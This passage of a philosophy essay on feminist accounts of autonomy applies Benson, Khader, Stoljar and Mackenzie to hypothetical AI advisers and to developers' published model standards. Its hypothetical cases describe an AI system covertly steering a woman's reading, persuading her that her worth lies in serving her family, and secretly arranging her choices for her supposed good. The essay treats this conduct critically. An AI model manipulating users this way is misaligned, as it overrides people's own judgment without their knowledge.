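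Allen argues that a procedural theorist can also explain Benson's case. He defends an account from Christman's early work, on which a person acts freely if she would accept the process that formed her motive. The physician's wife would reject that process if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. To avoid saying the same of the woman with the umbrella, Allen argues that she only acts on a false belief from the forecast, whereas the diagnosis makes the wife lose the ability to evaluate herself, which he calls primary self-esteem.

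Benson told Allen in correspondence that the wife keeps her skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them. Allen answers that without this trust, her skills are useless for most decisions that matter. The wife can look after her personal needs, but she might not be willing to decide whom to spend time with. Allen is convincing here, because a skill someone never dares to use can't help her govern herself.

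Mara's deferential case is harder for Allen to explain. The physician's wife has a false diagnosis to reject, but nobody has misinformed Mara, and she already knows how she came by her aim. She may have evaluated herself carefully and concluded that her view doesn't count, so Allen can't assume that she has lost the ability to evaluate herself. To correct that conclusion, someone would have to tell her that her view of her own life does count, which is a claim about value. If Allen added that claim to the facts she must know before she accepts or rejects the process, his test would no longer be neutral.

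In his chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, Benson allows that a condition about answering for one's conduct could be value-laden, like his own, or purely formal, like Andrea Westlund's, and he doesn't try to settle which is better. The value his condition relies on is modest, because it requires Mara to treat herself as someone whose view matters without specifying what she should then decide.

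Allen also doubts that autonomy requires people to feel able to explain themselves to others. He imagines Friedrich, who thinks he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich knows nobody would understand his decision, but he can still measure his conduct against his own ideals, so Allen counts him as free. This is a good objection to any account that requires confidence in persuading other people. Benson can answer part of it, because his condition concerns only standards that the person herself thinks others could appropriately apply. Friedrich may think no one else's standards apply to his becoming a hermit, and still be ready to answer for it if they did.

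Allen thinks that even a life of servitude can be free if the person accepts it on reflection as her calling. Benson could agree about a nun who says that her own will counts for nothing beside God's, if she considers herself competent to answer for her vow and could explain to her sister why she took it and why she keeps it. Mara fails Benson's test because, if her sister asked why she followed the system's advice, she would probably say that she was the wrong person to ask.

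## Choosing a test by what the verdict is for

In the deferential case, Mara passes Frankfurt's test and fails Benson's, and learning more about her wouldn't show which philosopher is right. Theorists usually try to settle such disagreements by finding more examples. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, doubts that this will work, because feminists react to the same examples in opposite ways. When a victim of racism joins an anti-racist movement, some see a model of autonomy, while Oshana thinks racism has diminished the person's autonomy.

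Khader proposes judging accounts of autonomy by how well they serve the purposes for which feminists need the concept. One purpose is to describe a character ideal, a trait worth cultivating. An autonomous woman is more likely to question the role she was raised to fill, notice when someone is dominating her and stand up for her own interests. The other purpose is to limit paternalism, which is interference with someone for her own good. If a choice is autonomous, other people have a reason not to interfere with it even when they think it unwise.

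### When good social conditions are part of autonomy

Khader criticizes constitutive accounts on which nobody can be autonomous without decent social conditions. Oshana's account is one example, and so is Stoljar's later suggestion that women need the freedom not to follow oppressive norms.

Khader first considers such accounts as character ideals. She imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, whose colleagues expect her to straighten her hair, dress expensively and be agreeable. If Lydia complies, clients think her more competent, but she helps to sustain the expectation. If she refuses, she hurts her career. An ideal of taking the opportunities her workplace offers would require her to subordinate herself, while an ideal of acting as though she already lived among equals would require her to sacrifice herself, probably for nothing, since norms rarely change until many people act together.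 This objection only affects theorists who offer their account as advice, and Oshana could answer that her account only describes Lydia's situation.

Khader has three objections to these accounts as limits on paternalism:

- If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, they have a weaker claim to run their own lives than the people who dominate them.
- The usual argument against coercing someone is that it violates her autonomy, but that argument fails if she has too little autonomy to violate. Coercion might even seem to give her more. Clare Chambers, for example, argues that a ban on breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.
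- Such accounts hide what people lose. If Lydia had come to enjoy her beauty routines and a reform took them away, the reformers could tell her that her new options had made her more autonomous.

In a society that oppresses women, an AI system that used an account like Oshana's to decide whose choices to respect would have more licence to steer Mara than to steer her brother, even if they had reasoned equally well.

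### How far the argument reaches

The tests of Hill, Superson and the early Stoljar concern what a person wants or believes, not how her society treats her, so these objections do not apply to them directly. Khader extends the objections to these tests anyway in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, though she admits that the connection is "not quite as logically tight". A woman can live under oppression without absorbing its norms, but in a society that teaches women that they count for less, more women than men will absorb such norms and fail the tests.

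The same is true of the self-regard tests, since oppression wears down people's trust in themselves, and even of some procedural tests. Khader accepts that oppressed people may do badly on accounts like Meyers's because nobody encouraged them to develop the skills. This troubles her less, because the disadvantage comes from a particular person's upbringing and isn't part of the definition. But a woman who sees through an oppressive norm can also pass Stoljar's original test, whatever her society is like. So Khader has a strong case against making good social conditions part of the definition of autonomy, but her objection to tests of what a person believes or wants is only a warning that they could be misused.

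The warning is still serious. Khader describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents have found because girls who finish school can't find decent jobs. An aid worker who thought the girl's choice wasn't really hers might try to raise her educational aspirations without asking why she made it, when she needed a job. Stoljar could answer that the girl is only responding to her circumstances and hasn't internalized anything. Khader agrees that most substantive theorists make this distinction, but thinks outsiders find it hard to apply, particularly when they already assume that anyone who follows a tradition hasn't thought about it.

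### Does a lack of autonomy permit interference?

Stoljar denies that finding someone's autonomy impaired justifies coercing them. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she argues that liberals permit coercion only to prevent harm. Indoctrination may have produced a Jehovah's Witness's belief that blood transfusions are wrong, but that doesn't entitle anyone to force him to change his mind. Coercion can also reduce the autonomy it is meant to promote. Khader had imagined a government that refused health care to poor women until they stopped going hungry to feed their male relatives. Stoljar replies that such a policy would take away some of the little autonomy these women have.

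Khader answers that liberals usually justify the harm principle by appealing to autonomy, so a theorist who redefines autonomy can't assume the principle will stay the same. She also thinks that coercion will often increase oppressed people's options, because their options are already so poor.

A better reply distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from actually doing so. Daventry takes this distinction from Oshana, who calls the first political autonomy and the second personal autonomy. Suzy Killmister adds that the capacity for autonomy may be enough to give someone the authority, even if she doesn't use it. Khader finds this split ad hoc, but people already make it in everyday life. A man who lets his mother choose all his furniture isn't governing that part of his life, but that doesn't give anyone else the right to choose it for him.

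Finding that an aim is not a person's own doesn't by itself permit anyone to override it, though people may conclude that it does. Khader quotes a collection on autonomy in plural societies whose editors report that some readers of relational theories infer that others need not respect women's "bad" choices. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

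These replies also mostly concern coercion, which an AI adviser rarely needs to use. Stoljar thinks governments may use noncoercive means to change people's ideas of a good life, and quotes Mackenzie's examples of reward schemes, health campaigns and arts subsidies. Citizens can see a health campaign and argue with it. The system in the covert case doesn't coerce Mara either, but she can't argue with its reading list because she doesn't know that anyone chose it. A developer who prohibited only coercion would therefore permit everything that happens to Mara in all four cases.

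### Is the verdict itself disrespectful?

Friedman, Meyers and others complain that substantive theorists disrespect oppressed women by calling them non-autonomous. Daventry tries to clarify this complaint using Stephen Darwall's distinction between *recognition respect*, which means giving someone due weight when deciding how to act, and *appraisal respect*, which means thinking well of them.

One worry about recognition is that people will deny a non-autonomous woman her moral rights, or even her status as a person. Daventry answers that theorists on both sides base rights and personhood on the capacity for autonomy, not its exercise. Meyers worries instead that substantive theories burden victims of oppression, because a woman would have to find her own way around patriarchal institutions to count as autonomous. Daventry replies that the people who cause or benefit from oppression have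 at least as much of a duty as she does to restore her autonomy. If she has an unfair duty to resist, as Carol Hay believes, that duty is another harm of oppression, and theorists shouldn't hide it.

Narayan and Friedman fear that theorists who appraise women's autonomy will overlook how skillfully women handle bad options. Daventry points out that autonomy comes in degrees on every account, so a theorist can credit a woman with careful planning and still find that she lacks self-respect. Stoljar distinguishes autonomy from agency, since someone whose autonomy is impaired can still weigh options and control herself. But she concedes that words like "deformed" can seem to blame a woman's psychology for what society has done to her, and recommends avoiding them.

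Daventry thinks respect may even require the verdict, because it would be patronizing to tell a woman that she has all the self-direction she could want when injustice has deprived her of some of it.

Daventry's answers work well for a claim in a philosophy journal, but she allows in a footnote that telling a particular person to her face that she lacked freedom or virtue would probably be disrespectful. An AI adviser can't avoid this difficulty so easily. If the system tells Mara that her wish to serve her family isn't really hers, she may start to doubt her own mind, as the physician's wife did. If it reaches the same verdict and acts on it, it is managing her without her knowledge. The least insulting course would be for the system to tell her what it thinks is wrong with the idea that a woman must earn her worth, and to say nothing about whose idea it is.

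### Standards for AI developers

Developers use the concept of autonomy for a third purpose when they decide how an AI system may influence people. They have to write their rules before they know who will use the system or what those people will want.

Sharma and colleagues come close to a procedural account. They oppose training AI assistants "to embody predetermined 'good' values", and think each person has to discover her own. They take this view partly from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them. In their main example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment "or vice versa". They object whichever way it pushes her. They warn that an AI system, "however well-intentioned", risks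 disempowering the user if it substitutes its own value judgments for hers.

Anthropic uses something closer to an endorsement test in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The test is whether a person who relies on Claude would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code probably would, since she may not want to learn programming. This resembles Christman's test and has the same weakness. In the deferential case, Mara might well endorse relying on the system because she has so little regard for her own judgment.

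OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The spec now lists human agency among five values, but its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. Within limits OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This approach is also content-neutral, and closer to taking people at their word than to asking what they would think on reflection. It works well when the person's values didn't come from the system. But in the oppressive case, if Mara asks the system to plan her week around her family, it would be faithfully serving a value that it had talked her into.

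Both companies also limit what their models will help with. Those limits don't turn their standards into strong substantive accounts of autonomy, because a company can refuse to help with an aim while accepting that it is the person's own, as a locksmith might when refusing to help a burglar.

Developers who train their models mainly on users' approval could fail any of these standards, because people often rate potentially disempowering conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to rank helpful, honest and harmless answers higher sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer above the other.

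### What each test would let an adviser do

The table shows what a system could do in the covert and oppressive cases if its developer adopted one of the tests as the only rule for shaping people's aims and the system applied that rule correctly.

| Rule | Covert case | Oppressive case |
|---|---|---|
| The aim must not be degrading | It may steer Mara secretly, since restoring a wetland degrades nobody | It may not persuade her to earn her worth by serving |
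| She must endorse the aim on reflection | It may steer her if she would still endorse the aim after learning how | It may persuade her, if she goes on endorsing the aim |
| Her reflection must be independent | It must tell her that it is choosing her reading, and show her other projects | It may argue openly, if it answers her objections and doesn't wear her down |
| She must be able to judge what is worthwhile | It may steer her if she could still recognise a worthless project | It may argue only if she stays able to question the norm |
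| She must have a justified sense of her own worth | It may steer her, though she may stop trusting herself if she finds out | It may not make her worth depend on her service |

The content rule works in the oppressive case only if the system can recognise a degrading aim, and the system that persuaded Mara could not. A system with better values could still be dangerous. If a second system, built on the view that women don't have to earn their worth, started advising Mara after she had given up painting, it might discount her wish to serve, because by the content rule that wish isn't her own. It could fill her reading with the lives of women painters and arrange for her to run into her old friends from the theatre. It would then be doing to her what the first system did in the covert case, even though its view of women was right. If it advised the girl with no prospect of a job, it might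 also talk her out of a marriage that was her only way out of poverty.

An endorsement rule has the opposite fault. It protects the aims people already have but hardly limits which new ones a persuasive system can give them. If the system could get Mara to endorse the wetland, the violins or sorting gravel by colour, it could give her any of these aims and still satisfy the rule.

A developer might try to fix this by asking for Mara's approval in advance. The system would have to ask her before it steered her reading or argued against painting, so she would be answering while she still painted. This rule is sensible for hidden influence but too strict for open argument, since a man brought up as a racist might refuse to hear arguments he would later be glad to have heard.

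The developer could instead use different tests for different decisions. Before influencing someone, a system should apply the demanding tests, including independence and self-regard. When deciding whether to respect an aim that someone already has, it should apply an undemanding one, such as Friedman's. A failed test would then restrict what the system may do to Mara without giving it more power over her. The first system should not have told her that her worth lay in service. But once service is her aim, a system should help her plan the family's meals if she asks, and tell her openly if it thinks the aim is a mistake. Stoljar's concession that a thin account of autonomy may suit decisions about state interference supports using an undemanding test for existing aims.

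The drawback of this arrangement is that Mara may listen to the second system, disagree and go on serving for the rest of her life. But to override her, the second system would have to be right about what is good for women and what is good for Mara, and the system that persuaded her to serve was just as confident that it was right about both.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie also thinks that the right test depends on the situation. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she argues that theorists often talk past each other because they treat autonomy as one thing with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She divides it into three dimensions:

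- **Self-determination** means having the freedom and opportunities to decide what to value, who to be and what to do.
- **Self-governance** means having the skills to make choices that fit one's own identity, and being able to accept that identity on reflection.
- **Self-authorization** means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It involves being ready to answer to others for one's reasons, having self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, and being someone whom others recognise as autonomous.

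People can have each dimension of autonomy to different degrees, and a loss in one often causes a loss in another. For instance, an employee whose boss and colleagues subject her to constant racist and sexist abuse may stop trusting her own judgment and then choose badly.

The division explains many of the conflicting verdicts on Mara. In the deferential case, she has plenty of opportunities and may have the skills to choose among them, but she lacks self-authorization. In the covert case, she trusts herself, but the system has interfered with her self-governance by controlling what she considers. In the oppressive case, her old projects are still open to her, but she no longer thinks she has worth apart from her service. Frankfurt and Benson may be answering different questions about her.

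Mackenzie proposes different thresholds for different purposes. In a democracy, citizens should have extensive liberties and opportunities, but should not have to show much skill at governing themselves to count as autonomous. In a hospital, staff should focus on whether a patient can make a decision that fits her values and answer for it. Patients who can't should usually get help deciding, though sometimes a guardian or relative has to decide for them.

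She doesn't say how the dimensions combine into an overall verdict, and Khader argues that this leaves the problem of paternalism unsolved. If opportunities are part of autonomy, a gain in opportunities might make up for overriding someone's will. Suppose an AI system finds Mara grants and contacts that open up a dozen new careers, and then manipulates her into choosing one of them. With invented scores out of ten, the result might look like this:

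| | Self-determination | Self-governance | Self-authorization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| After | 10 | 4 | 8 | 22 |

The system has made Mara slightly more autonomous by her total score, but less autonomous by her lowest score, which has fallen from 5 to 4. If she needed at least 6 for self-governance, she would now fall below the threshold, however many careers she could choose from.

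Mackenzie could give self-governance priority, so that no number of new opportunities made up for losing it. Khader thinks this would be ad hoc unless self-governance were the true core of autonomy, and then there would be little reason to call opportunities part of autonomy. She adds that counting them has odd results. Suppose sexism has kept a girl out of an advanced mathematics class, and she walks into it because she has the wrong room number. She would seem to be exercising her autonomy by mistake. This example is less of a problem for Mackenzie than Khader suggests, since Mackenzie could say the girl has gained an opportunity but hasn't yet governed herself in using it.

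Khader's own method also gives Mackenzie a reason for the priority. If a verdict is used to decide who should have the final say over Mara's life, her ability to form and act on her own judgment matters more than how many careers are open to her. If it is used to decide what a government owes its citizens, opportunities may matter more. The weights would then depend on how the verdict is used.

A developer would still have to decide how well someone must be able to govern herself before an AI system may try to change her aims. Mackenzie discusses thresholds for citizens and patients but not for people who take advice from a machine. A low threshold might be enough when the system suggests a weekend hobby, but it should be much higher before the system argues that Mara should give up painting and the theatre.
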